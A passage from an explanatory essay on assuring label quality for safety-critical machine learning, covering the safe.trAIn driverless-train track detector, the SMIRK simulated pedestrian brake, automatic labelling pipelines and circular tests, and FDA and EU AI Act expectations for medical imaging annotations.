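Abrecht and colleagues call perfect labelling an elusive goal, partly because the right label depends on the ODD. A road worker's board doesn't matter to a shuttle that never leaves a closed campus, but it does to a car that drives through roadworks. The same labels could therefore have a fault rate of 0.1% for the shuttle and 0.3% for the car. A supplier can't provide one fault rate that is right for both customers, so each needs the guideline to work out its own.

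## How a driverless-train project turned label quality into checkable requirements

A buyer can use the annotation guideline to judge individual labels, but an assessor also has to decide when there is enough evidence that the labels as a whole are good. The German research project safe.trAIn tried to make this decision easier by writing requirements for label quality that a developer either meets or fails. From January 2022 to March 2025, Siemens and 15 partners studied how to argue that a driverless regional train would detect people and large objects on the line. Driverless metros already run on closed lines, but a regional train may meet a fallen tree or someone crossing the track.

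*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the approach with one component, the track detector. It turns a camera image into a mask, in which every pixel is 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it doesn't. The labels are masks too. According to *safe.trAIn*, the final report of the trainmaker Siemens Mobility (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), the train uses the track's position to work out the danger zone ahead and decide whether an object is in its path. If the detector puts the track in the wrong place, the train may ignore a person standing on it.

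### What counts as a rail

Annotators can produce very different labels for this detector without making a mistake, because they can interpret the same instruction differently. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that one annotator might mark only the rails, while another marks the whole track. On a standard-gauge line, the rails are 1.435 metres apart and the top of each is about 7 cm wide. The first annotator would mark two strips with a combined width of about 14 cm, and the second a band almost 1.6 metres wide. The intersection over union of their masks would be only about 0.09.

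The whole track is probably the more useful definition for a train that has to find obstacles in its path, and it is easier to label at a distance. According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the detection system was supposed to have a range of 600 metres. At that distance, a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 30-degree view would show a rail as less than one pixel wide and the track as about 20 pixels wide, so an annotator who had to mark only the rails would be guessing.

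### From a safety concern to five requirements

Schnitzer and colleagues start from a list of AI safety concerns, meaning AI-specific problems that could make a system less safe. The safe.trAIn list has 22 concerns, including "inaccurate data labels". Abrecht and colleagues include "insufficient labeling quality" among their 14 concerns for automated driving. Both lists build on one that Bosch engineers published in 2020.

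Abrecht and colleagues also describe how a concern can lead to an accident. The concern creates a weakness in the network, and when some condition triggers that weakness, the network produces a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave dangerously. For example, if annotators leave the mask empty wherever snow covers the track, the detector learns to do the same, and nobody notices until it snows. The detector then finds no track ahead, and the train may treat a person on the line as harmless. Abrecht and colleagues apply the concern to every source of labels, including sensors and algorithms.

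A list like this makes it harder for a developer to forget about labels, but nobody can check whether their quality is "sufficient" without a more precise requirement. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore set three goals:

- The labelling process produces accurate labels.
- The developer measures how accurate the labels are and how they affect the model's performance.
- Software detects inaccurate labels, and someone deals with them.

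Under these goals are five requirements, each of which is either true or false. The paper describes some of the evidence, such as a knowledge test for annotators, but doesn't discuss who keeps it. If the developer outsources annotation, the records would probably be distributed like this:

| Requirement | Record that would prove it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling process follows established quality assurance guidelines | Every version of the guidelines, and a log of which batch followed which version | Annotation company |
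| Annotators pass a test on the labelling guideline | The questions, pass mark, results and guideline version | Annotation company |
| A person reviews more than x% of the labels | A list of the reviewed images, with the labels before and after review | Whoever did the review |
| Bad labels reduce performance by no more than a set amount | Both sets of labels, the training settings and the scores | Developer |
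| Someone corrects or removes every label that software rates below a threshold | The ratings, the threshold and what happened to each image | Developer, or the annotation company if it makes the corrections |

The annotation company would hold the first two records, and often the third. A developer that didn't ask for them in the contract might be unable to prove that the company met the requirements, even if it did. Getting these records is harder with a public dataset, because the developer usually has no contract with the annotators. Meller and colleagues report that safe.trAIn trained components partly on OSDaR23, the rail dataset that Deutsche Bahn's engineers later checked. OSDaR23's public labelling guide doesn't show that anyone tested the annotators on it.

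Schnitzer and colleagues suggest starting the guidelines from the labelling procedures of well-known datasets such as ImageNet and COCO, then refining them with experts. Developers should be cautious about this, because Penquitt and colleagues found many bounding boxes missing from COCO, and procedures designed for research on everyday photographs may not be good enough for a train.

The review requirement has a more serious gap, because it measures how much work the reviewers did rather than how accurate the labels are. Suppose a developer sets x at 19%, reviews 20% of the labels, finds that half of them are wrong and corrects those. The developer has met the requirement, but about 40% of all labels are probably still wrong. The requirement should also set a maximum error rate for the reviewed labels and specify what happens to the unreviewed ones if that rate is exceeded.

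The last requirement is to use confident learning to flag suspect labels. Deleting the flagged images is riskier than correcting them, since they are often images the model handles poorly. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 50 of which show snow, and the detector scores 0.9 on ordinary images and 0.4 on snowy ones, for an average of 0.875. If the developer deletes 40 of the snowy images, the average rises to about 0.895, although the detector hasn't improved. A record of the deleted images would let an assessor notice this.

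### Testing how much bad labels matter

The requirement on performance loss comes with an experiment, which Schnitzer and colleagues call a sensitivity analysis. It works as follows:

1. The developer takes a set of training images with accurate labels.
2. It copies the set and deliberately corrupts the labels in the copy, for example by making every mask a few pixels too narrow.
3. It trains the same model once on each set, with the same architecture, starting weights and other settings.
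4. It tests both models on separate images with accurate labels.
5. It compares their scores.

The developer meets the requirement if

|PI(F_acc) − PI(F_inacc)| ≤ ε

F_acc is the model trained on accurate labels, and F_inacc is the one trained on corrupted labels. PI is the performance indicator, here the mean intersection over union on the test images. The developer has to choose the limit ε in advance. If ε is 0.02 and the models score 0.90 and 0.89, the difference is 0.01, which is below the limit, so the developer passes.

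This is a good design because the two training sets contain the same images, so differences in weather or scenery can't explain the result. But training involves chance, and one pair of models might differ by 0.01 even if the labels had no effect. The developer should train several pairs and compare the averages. Schnitzer and colleagues also warn that the result applies to the model on the train only if its training setup is the same as that of the two test models.

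A small average loss can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose 2% of the test images show snow, and the corrupted labels leave out the track in every snowy training image. The second model finds no track in snow but scores 0.90 on the other images. If the developer averages the scores over all images, the second model gets 0.882 and passes with a loss of 0.018. For robustness, Schnitzer and colleagues set a separate threshold for each operating condition, such as bad weather or poor light. Doing the same for label errors would reveal the failure in snow.

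The test covers only the errors the developer simulates. Making masks slightly too narrow, for example, doesn't test what happens when annotators confuse two tracks at a junction. Passing also proves little if 5% of the real labels are wrong and the developer corrupts only 1%. The supplier's review log would help because it records which mistakes annotators made and how often.

The experiment also needs accurate labels. If everyone involved believes that "rail" means only the metal, the supposedly accurate labels contain that mistake too, and both models learn it. The experiment does not cover faults in the developer's test labels for the final product, which need a separate limit like the one in the stop-sign example.

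### Random and systematic errors in training

Schnitzer and colleagues aim to control random labelling errors but eliminate systematic ones. They cite research from 2018 to 2022 as evidence that neural networks can learn well despite random errors, but note that the exact effect of wrong labels is still an open problem.

In a 2018 experiment they cite, Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled example they added 100 with random labels, and the networks still reached more than 90% accuracy. If the 100 random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets about ten of them. The correct label gives the right digit about 11, and with enough images a network can pick up that small difference. If all the wrong labels for 7s had been 1s, the network would have learned to classify 7s as 1s.

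The same reasoning applies to some errors in track masks. If some annotators draw the edge three pixels too far out and others three pixels too far in, the errors roughly cancel out, but if all of them draw it too far in, the detector will learn to predict a track that is too narrow.

But random errors can still do harm, because missing labels don't cancel out. Suppose annotators overlook 30% of people at random. For a clearly visible person, a detector trained on these labels may learn to report a probability of about 0.7 instead of nearly 1. If the train brakes only when the probability is above 0.8, it won't brake for that person. A developer could lower the threshold, but would first have to know that labels are missing, and would probably get more false alarms.

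More recent results fit the idea that models learn systematic errors, although they come from road data. Penquitt and colleagues tested two detectors against more complete labels for the KITTI dataset. The one never tuned to KITTI improved, while the one trained on the original labels lost most of its score, apparently because it had learned to leave out the same objects as the annotators. The detectors also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and it doesn't test random errors.

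A train developer could get better evidence from its own sensitivity test. It could erase the track from a random 5% of the training masks, repeat the test with the same number of masks chosen only from scenes in snow or at junctions, and compare the two losses in each condition. I expect the errors concentrated in snow or at junctions to do much more damage there, but the result may depend on the model and the amount of data.

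### Open thresholds and later results

Schnitzer and colleagues don't give values for x, ε or the confident-learning threshold, and they report no results from the sensitivity test. They left the details open so that the method would suit different applications, and they don't claim that the evidence they describe is enough to rule out a concern. This is reasonable for a methods paper, but a developer could nominally meet the requirements by choosing lenient thresholds.

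Meller and colleagues report that the project did set a target for the whole system, which may miss an obstacle in at most 1% of the cases where one is present. In principle, a developer could derive ε from this figure by deciding how much of the 1% to allow for track errors and finding out how far the mask can be wrong before the train misjudges an obstacle's position. This would be difficult. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, acknowledge that the effect of a concern on the safety of the whole system may be unclear, and leave the thresholds to a team of domain, safety and AI experts.

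Zeller and Schnitzer, who both work at Siemens, say existing methods can mitigate inaccurate labels, though their paper gives no label error rates to support this. By contrast, they say the project couldn't demonstrate that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real images or with unreliable behaviour in rare situations. Meller and colleagues report that Siemens Mobility still uses the labelling process developed in the project, which combines thorough manual inspection with automated checks.

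The project's assessors were less satisfied with the overall safety case. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* (Röhrig, 2025) describes a trial assessment by the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The assessors were not yet convinced in places by the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, or by the evidence that the tests were representative and statistically significant. The system also didn't detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. Röhrig still considers the basic method promising if a developer applies it more thoroughly. Because TÜV Rheinland was a partner in the project, its criticism is more credible than its praise.

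Late data may explain some of these weaknesses. The project ran three months over schedule, partly because test data was missing. In *safe.trAIn*, the final report of the Düsseldorf university of applied sciences, Geerkens and Sieberichs say that labelled driving data was limited and arrived late, which made it harder to check data quality thoroughly. A developer who wants to measure label errors and run the sensitivity test should therefore plan for both before ordering the labels.

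The project left out proof that the software tools were suitable, so neither TÜV Rheinland nor TÜV NORD examined it. TÜV NORD warns that errors in such tools are harder to find than in conventional development. For example, a program that converts label files could shift every mask by a few pixels. The detector would then train on the wrong pixels, even if annotators had passed their test and reviewers had approved every mask on screen. A developer could catch this by checking some labels in the final training files as well as in the annotation tool.

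To use the track detector for a safety function, a developer would also have to justify deviating from the railway software standard EN 50716 for that application. As Röhrig explains, the standard advises against machine learning at all four safety integrity levels. Siemens Mobility has since demonstrated driverless operation on an open network in a separate project, AutomatedTrain, according to Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation*. But that project covers only trains without passengers at no more than 40 km/h, as Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* specifies, and their safety is much easier to argue than that of a regional train at full speed.

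## What to record when software makes the labels, as in the SMIRK braking system

A test that annotators have to pass, like the one in safe.trAIn, is no use as evidence for labels that software made. In a simulator, the software draws the pedestrian, so it has a record of which pixels belong to them. Software that labels recordings from a real road has no such record and may fail to detect the pedestrian.

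SMIRK is an example of the easier case. It is a pedestrian emergency brake that the Swedish research institute RISE and several companies built for a simulated car. Borg and colleagues published its code, its safety case and its 185 GB dataset so that others could examine and reuse them.

### How the simulator produced boxes

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a trained detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second model, the "safety cage", rejects images that look too different from the training data. The car brakes if the detector finds a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image.

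The team generated the images with scripts for the ESI Pro-SiVIC simulator. In each scenario, a figure walks or runs in a straight line in front of a stationary car. Eight figures and 616 combinations of speed, direction and starting position gave 4,928 scenarios, and the team added 100 with objects such as cones and spheres. For every image, the simulator saved a second image that marked the pedestrian's pixels, and a script turned those pixels into a bounding box.

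Borg and colleagues set three accuracy requirements. Every box must contain the whole pedestrian, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian, and every pedestrian must have a correct label. For example, if a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, the box may be at most 44 pixels wide and 110 pixels high.

The SMIRK team treated label accuracy as "implicit" because the labels came from the simulator's ground truth. They also inspected a sample by hand, but the paper doesn't give the sample size. They ran automated tests as well, for example to confirm that every bounding box lay inside its image.

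This is mostly reasonable, but a simulator's label can be exact and still unhelpful. In one published example, the detector boxed the visible part of a pedestrian, but the simulator's box was much larger, probably because it included a single pixel of the pedestrian further down. The two boxes had an intersection over union of only 0.3, so the test counted the detection as a false alarm. The simulator's box seems to meet all three requirements, although a human annotator would probably have ignored the stray pixel.

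### What the safety case covers and what outsiders can check

In the safety case, Borg and colleagues claim to have enough evidence that the pedestrian detector is safe within its ODD. This ODD is very narrow: a rural road on a clear day, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Borg and colleagues leave out security and warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

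The eight figures are six adults, a boy and a male road worker. None is a wheelchair user or scooter rider, so the detector has no examples of either to learn from, even if every label is accurate. A list of the figures reveals this gap, but an error rate for the labels would not.

Because the pixel-level labels are public, an outsider can recompute every box and test the 10% rule on the whole dataset. The published requirements are also worth comparing with the results. One requirement is that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. This allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the limit in the results tables is 3%. On the final verification data, the detector and safety cage together had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences. Borg and colleagues count the requirement as met, although 2.3% exceeds the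 original limit of 1%.

The tables also show that the detector alone missed 165 of 1,031 pedestrians (16%) at the edge of the image, compared with 0.18% of all pedestrians within 50 metres. An assessor who saw only the overall rate wouldn't know to ask about people stepping into view.

Pro-SiVIC is a commercial product, so outsiders can run the team's scripts only if they have access to it, and they can't inspect how it marks pixels. Although the project set out to be fully transparent, the companies worried about liability, and the team largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what.

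Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, but they expect data management to change a great deal. A real camera doesn't label the pixels that belong to a pedestrian.

### How a model labels real recordings

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a present-day pipeline for driving data, which they call a data flywheel because each round should improve both the dataset and the model. It works roughly like this:

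1. Engineers work out what the dataset lacks, such as roads at night, and plan drives to record it.
2. Software selects useful recordings by their metadata, by map data and by how well the images match a text description.
3. Offline models label objects, lanes, traffic lights, signs and free space.
4. An automatic check looks for errors in the labels. It uses SAM, a model that outlines objects, and OpenCLIP, which matches images with text.
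5. Flagged items go back to the annotation system for relabelling.
6. Developers retrain the driving model on the updated data and put it back into use, and its mistakes there supply items for the next round.

An offline model can be larger and slower than one that has to run in a car. It can also use later frames, in which a half-hidden pedestrian may have stepped into view. Its labels can therefore be better than those the car could produce while driving.

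Abbaspour and colleagues call expert verification critical for complex scenes, such as those where objects hide each other, but they don't say what share of labels people review. Suppose the offline model leaves 2% of pedestrians unlabelled, the automatic check flags half of these omissions, and people correct nine in ten of the flagged ones. Then 1.1% of pedestrians remain unlabelled, or about 1.8% if the check flags only one omission in ten. In both cases the supplier could truthfully say that people reviewed every flagged item.

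### How accurate automatic labels are

The choice of confidence threshold alone can greatly change a dataset's labels. A model gives each possible object a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software keeps only those above the threshold. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) used three general-purpose models to label images that people had already labelled, including 70,000 from the driving dataset BDD. The table shows the BDD results for one model, Grounding DINO, on images where people had drawn 1,286,871 boxes.

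| Threshold | Boxes kept | Share of boxes that were correct | Share of human-labelled objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,381,568 | 48% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 190,577 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 655 | 96% | Less than 0.1% |

A buyer who spot-checked boxes would prefer the dataset in the last row, even though it has almost no labels. Griffin and colleagues warn against high thresholds for this reason. Detectors trained on labels made at a threshold of 0.8 did worse than those trained at 0.2 or 0.5 in nearly every comparison.

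The wording of the class names also matters, because these models search for whatever the text prompt describes. Some of them failed at every threshold to label anything as a "rider", BDD's class for people on bicycles and motorcycles. Detectors trained on labels from the model YOLO-World had an average precision of 0 for riders, compared with 31 for a detector trained on human labels. Griffin and colleagues think more descriptive class names could probably fix such omissions. The prompt therefore serves partly as an annotation guideline, and a safety engineer should be able to read it.

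These results are weak evidence of how accurate a carmaker's own labelling model would be, since that model would have learned from driving data. Also, nobody corrected the labels. Developers are still interested because automatic labelling is much cheaper. Griffin and colleagues, most of whom work at the data software company Voxel51, estimate that an annotation service would charge about $46,000 for the BDD boxes, whereas labelling the images with YOLO-World cost 29 cents.

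Software can also label more accurately than people. In the KITTI experiment in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, the researchers first carefully redrew the boxes themselves. The dataset's original boxes had a mean intersection over union of 84.7% with the redrawn boxes, compared with 86.9% for a detector's boxes.

Crowded scenes and small objects remain difficult to label automatically. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) compares three automatic methods with human labels of people in 620 indoor images. The method based on SAM3, a newer version of SAM, found at least 88% of the people in every scene. But in the densest scene it produced 3,596 detections for 2,128 people, and only 52% of the detections were correct. For radar data, *Automatic Labelling & Semantic Segmentation with 4D Radar Tensors* (2025) reports slightly worse results for pedestrians and bicycles than for vehicles on 50 expert-labelled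 frames.

### Why reviewers miss wrong proposals

*IndoorCrowd* recommends SAM3 as a starting point for human correction because people can easily remove false detections. In the densest scene they would have to remove about 1,700, and they might not. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling ambiguous videos received segments proposed by a model. They accepted 24% unchanged and edited most of the others, but deleted none. The paper points out that even people who edit a lot may be adjusting the model's structure rather than thinking of their own.

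The KITTI experiment is more relevant to carmakers. Reviewers who weren't shown where the detector was uncertain tended to adjust boxes that were already good and largely left the uncertain ones unchanged. They raised the mean overlap from 86.9% to 88.3%, about a tenth of the gap to a perfect match. Reviewers who saw the detector's uncertainty reached 89.0% and were slightly faster.

Laziness may be part of the explanation. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked software's labels for tables of emissions data. Those who had to correct each label they marked as wrong missed more errors, though they also changed fewer correct labels. A reviewer of driving images can approve a box with a click, but usually has to draw a new one after rejecting it. An annotation company could have one person judge the boxes and another redraw the rejected ones. Participants in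 the experiment with a less favourable view of AI also caught more errors, but over half of all participants skipped the attitude survey.

Labels proposed by software do not always influence people, as Penquitt and colleagues found with proposed classes in KITTI. Reviewers of street scenes probably notice when software labels a cyclist as a tram, but they seem much less likely to notice that a box is slightly too short. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model did influence crowdworkers on a subjective task, but it did not establish whether experts would be influenced less.

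### The extra facts a safety case needs

For simulated data, the developer should keep the simulator's version, the scripts and the list of objects it could show, as SMIRK's team did for the most part. When a model labels real recordings, an assessor needs more:

| Record | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Labelling model and version for each label | To find the affected labels when someone discovers a fault in one version |
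| The labelling model's training data | To see whether it shares data with the model under test |
| Text prompts or class definitions | To see whether they cover cases such as riders |
| Confidence threshold for each class | To judge how many uncertain objects the software dropped |
| Automatic checks and the items they flagged | To work out which errors the checks would miss |
| Share of labels that people reviewed, and how the supplier chose them | To know whether the review covered anything the software hadn't flagged |
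| Whether reviewers saw the proposal first, and what they changed | To judge how independent their approval was |

A supplier can save most of these facts automatically, so they are easier to collect than records of how people worked. The training data is probably an exception, because a supplier that uses another company's model may not know what that model was trained on. The supplier should then say so, because an assessor who doesn't know the training data can't assume that the labelling model and the tested model make different mistakes.

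### When the labelling model and the tested model share mistakes

A test is circular if the labels come from a model that tends to miss the same things as the model under test. Suppose a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians, and the labelling model and the tested model each miss 300 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will have only about nine misses in common. The tested model's other 291 misses are among the 9,700 labelled pedestrians, so the measured miss rate is 3%, which is correct. But if both models tend to miss people in dark clothes at night, they might have 240 misses in common. Only 60 misses would then be counted, and the measured rate would be 0.6%, a fifth of the real rate.

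This can easily happen in a pipeline like the one Abbaspour and colleagues describe. If developers train the driving model on the offline model's labels and then test it against more of those labels, they measure how well it imitates the offline model, including its mistakes. The automatic check may not help, because SAM and OpenCLIP are also trained models and might overlook the same people.

Griffin and colleagues' results contain a possible example. Two of their models, YOLO-World and YOLOE, learned from the same three public datasets, and detectors trained on labels from either model scored 0 for riders. The cause may be the vague class name rather than the shared data. Either way, the failure was visible only because people had labelled the test images. If one of these models had labelled those images too, the test would have shown no missed riders.

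*LabelAny3D* (2026) presents software that draws 3D boxes around objects in ordinary photographs. People reviewed the software's proposals to create a benchmark of 5,373 labels, of which 3,146 (59%) are proposals they accepted without changes. The paper then scores the original proposals against this benchmark and concludes that their accuracy is "human-like". This comparison is circular because the accepted proposals match the benchmark by definition, including any whose faults the reviewers overlooked. Rival methods scored on the same benchmark don't have this advantage.

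Adding more models may not solve the problem. *JABER* (2026) warns that AI annotators may agree because they share training data, model families or prompts, and that common quality-control methods wrongly count this agreement as strong evidence of correctness.

ISO/PAS 8800 already calls for independent datasets. The violations that Abbaspour and colleagues list all concern the recordings. One example is putting neighbouring video frames in both the training and test sets. A developer could avoid all of these violations by recording the test set in another city, but the datasets would still not be independent if the same model labelled both.

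Kläs and colleagues' upper limit for the stop-sign detector, the measured failure rate plus the label-fault rate, still holds when the mistakes overlap. In the example with 10,000 pedestrians, it gives 0.6% + 3% = 3.6%, which is above the true failure rate of 3%. But the developer has to know that 3% of labels are missing, and can't learn this from a model that misses the same pedestrians or from reviewers who look only at its boxes.

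The most direct solution is to have people label a random sample of whole images without seeing any proposals. BDD has about 18 objects per image, so a sample of 3,000 images would need about 55,000 boxes. At the low price Griffin and colleagues assume, this would cost about $2,000. If each box took nearly four minutes, as the most careful KITTI labels did, the work would take about 3,500 hours. A developer could reduce the work by asking people to label only pedestrians and riders, as long as they still search the whole image for them.

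## What US and EU regulators ask about the labels behind a medical imaging device

Makers of medical devices often buy labels, as carmakers do, but they also face regulators who want to know who judged each image and how. Carmakers have to persuade their suppliers to explain how they made the labels, with little law to help them.

Software that marks suspected tumours on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) can get some of its labels from biopsies, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. A biopsy shows whether a lump was cancer, but a radiologist still has to mark where the lump is on the image. Doctors rarely biopsy women whose mammograms look normal, so the label "no tumour" usually depends on a radiologist's opinion, or on the woman still being free of cancer at a later check.

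### What the FDA wants to know

To sell the software in the US, the maker would apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), probably through the 510(k) procedure. This requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the "predicate". *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of AI devices take this route.

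The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, sets out what an application should contain. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final version won't bind makers, who can take another approach if it satisfies the law, but the FDA will probably question a maker that leaves its labels out of an application.

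The FDA defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each patient's condition. It asks about the reference standard and annotation under separate headings, but the two overlap. For example, the reference standard for software that marks tumours includes each tumour's position, which someone has to draw. The answers in this table are invented examples of what the maker of such software might write.

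| What the FDA asks | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| How did you establish the reference standard, and how uncertain is it? | Biopsy for suspected cancers and two years of follow-up for other women. Some slow-growing cancers may take longer to appear. |
| What do you do with unclear or missing results? | We leave out women without follow-up and report how many there were. |
| How many clinicians judged the cases, and what are their qualifications? | Three radiologists, each with at least ten years in breast imaging. |
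| What did they see, and which grading protocol did they use? | The mammogram, earlier images and the biopsy report, but not the software's output or each other's answers. |
| How much do the clinicians' judgments vary? | All three agreed on 88% of cases. |
| What expertise, training and instructions did the annotators have? | The guideline is attached, including its rule for tumours with blurred edges. |
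| How do you check annotations and settle disagreements? | The majority decides, and a fourth radiologist checks a random sample. |
| What do you do about incorrect annotations? | We correct them, save a new version of the dataset and repeat the test. |

The FDA wants this information for both training and test data, with reasons for any differences between the two. A maker might pay technicians to label 50,000 training images and specialists to label 1,000 test images. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but a reviewer would want to know whether both groups followed the same rules.

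The FDA asks how many clinicians contributed to the reference standard, but it does not ask how many annotators labelled each image, only about their expertise, instructions and checks. This leaves a small gap. If a single technician labelled each training image, the reviewer would have to infer this from the answer about disagreements.

The FDA also recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions, which makes their agreement more informative, as the stop-sign example showed. But the draft sets no minimum level of agreement. The maker has to assess whether the variation between annotators is within commonly accepted standards for the task, and that assessment can be disputed if the profession has no such standard.

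Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate. This guards against some false patterns. For example, if every training image of a melanoma includes a ruler, a model can learn to detect the ruler, and testing on images from another hospital would probably expose the problem. But if the same radiologists labelled the images from every hospital, the test would miss a bad rule in the labelling guideline. The FDA's advice on data management does not call for separate annotators.

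### How two radiologists labelled mammograms in Moscow

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes tests of a system in which AI replaces one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. Two radiologists, each with more than five years of mammography experience, labelled the test images. They could consult patients' records, including biopsies from the 12 months after the mammogram. Laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the malignant cases, but the benign labels relied only on the two radiologists' agreement.

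The labels had only two values, "with pathology" and "without pathology". The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and counted categories 3, 4 and 5 as "with pathology". Category 3 means "probably benign", so another maker could reasonably count it as "without pathology". If 5% of a hospital's mammograms fell into category 3, the two makers could give those images opposite labels without either making a mistake. A hospital comparing the two products' scores would need to know how each maker labelled category 3.

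*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* included only images on which both radiologists agreed, so it did not assess how much radiologists vary. Excluding the other images probably made the test easier. Suppose the radiologists agree on 900 of 1,000 mammograms, and the software is right on 95% of those (855) but only 70% of the other 100. The maker would report 95% accuracy, although accuracy on all 1,000 would be 92.5%.

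The FDA warns about a similar problem with software that rejects poor images before analysing them, because some of those images may be difficult rather than poor. It recommends reporting how many cases are excluded and recalculating the result as if the device had failed on all of them. Counting the 100 disputed mammograms as failures would give a worst case of 85.5%. The true figure is probably much closer to 92.5%, but the worst case shows how much the unscored images could change the result. A third radiologist could also settle the disputes so that the test could include those images.

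The study's readers can work through these problems because the paper describes its reference standard. Few makers are so open.

### What the public can find out

An application to the FDA is confidential, and the public normally sees only a summary. The FDA recommends that this summary describe how the device uses AI, what kind of model it contains, the size and source of the datasets, the patients' demographics and how the maker kept the test data separate. The list does not include annotators' qualifications, instructions or disagreements. An optional "model card", a short standard description of the model, would also name the reference standard.

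The FDA's hypothetical example shows how little a description of the reference standard may reveal. In the example, software detects "Disease X" from the heart's electrical signals. The reference standard is an ultrasound scan within 30 days, and patients have the disease if the wall of the heart's left ventricle is at least 15 mm thick. The description omits who measured the wall and how closely repeated measurements agreed. If one person measures 15 mm and another measures 14 mm, the patient's label depends on whose measurement is used.

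Real summaries tend to contain less. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk et al., 2024) examined 98 radiology devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) by October 2023. All of them detect or diagnose disease or help doctors decide which patients to see first. None of the makers disclosed their annotation instructions in the summary, on the product's web page or in a linked publication, and only one gave access to its training data.

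The summaries of 56 devices did not explain how the maker had defined the ground truth. Another 27 referred to experts without giving their qualifications. The other 15 were more specific: seven used biopsies, five had experts apply an established clinical standard, and three relied on measurements from a medical device. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for 13 devices, and only three of those gave clear definitions.

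AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* reports an earlier count, in which 51.6% of the summaries for 151 algorithms specified the ground truth used in clinical validation. In Youssef and colleagues' sample, 43% gave at least some information, and many of those mentioned only unnamed experts. The two teams looked at different devices and may have counted vague statements differently, but in both samples a hospital reading a summary has roughly an even chance of finding any information about who determined the ground truth.

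All the devices in these two counts predate the 2025 draft, but makers seem to have had little reason to publish more since. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024 and reports that fewer than a fifth of the summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick people the device classifies correctly) and specificity (the same share for healthy people). Makers that don't publish their full results are unlikely to volunteer how often their radiologists disagreed.

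The counts measure what makers publish, which may be much less than what they did or told the FDA. When the FDA added 211 AI devices to its public list, it provided "releasable information" but left out most of what applicants had submitted, as Carey noted in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. So the counts don't show that 56 makers had no defined ground truth. Outsiders can't tell whether FDA reviewers saw all 98 guidelines or very few of them.

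A larger and more recent count should take fairly little work. Li and colleagues used a language model to extract facts from 1,227 summaries, whose descriptions of a test ranged from a few sentences to several pages. The model's answers on the number of test sites matched those of human reviewers 82% of the time. Researchers could use the same method to look for annotators' qualifications, but people would have to check a sample because the summaries describe experts in many ways.

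The missing information also makes it hard to compare a device with its predicate. Youssef and colleagues traced the breast-imaging product Transpara back to OsteoDetect, which detects bone fractures. Eight of the 17 breast devices in one part of their sample claimed equivalence to Transpara. Labels for tumours can't have much in common with labels for broken bones. Even two breast devices may be hard to compare. If a new device finds 87% of tumours and its predicate 82%, the new one may be better, or its maker may have left the doubtful cases out of the reference standard.

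Publishing longer summaries would not necessarily help. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, propose that a summary can contain a lot of technical and procedural detail yet give outsiders few ways to assess a device. They write about fairness and present this as a hypothesis that needs testing. The idea also fits labels well, because a radiologist learns less from a page about the network's architecture than from one sentence about category 3.

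### What the EU's AI Act requires

To sell the same software in the EU, the maker will also have to comply with the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI products that an outside body must assess under the EU's medical device rules. Nearly all diagnostic software needs such an assessment.

Article 10 requires the maker to manage training, validation and test data in ways that suit the system's purpose, and it explicitly includes annotation and labelling. The maker must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which presumably include the decision to count "probably benign" as pathology.

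The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for their purpose. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the words "to the best extent possible", so no maker could have met its standard. The final wording is realistic, but compliance is hard to check. A maker whose labels are 2% wrong could argue that a second reading of every image would have cost too much, and the Article gives an assessor no figure with which to challenge that argument.

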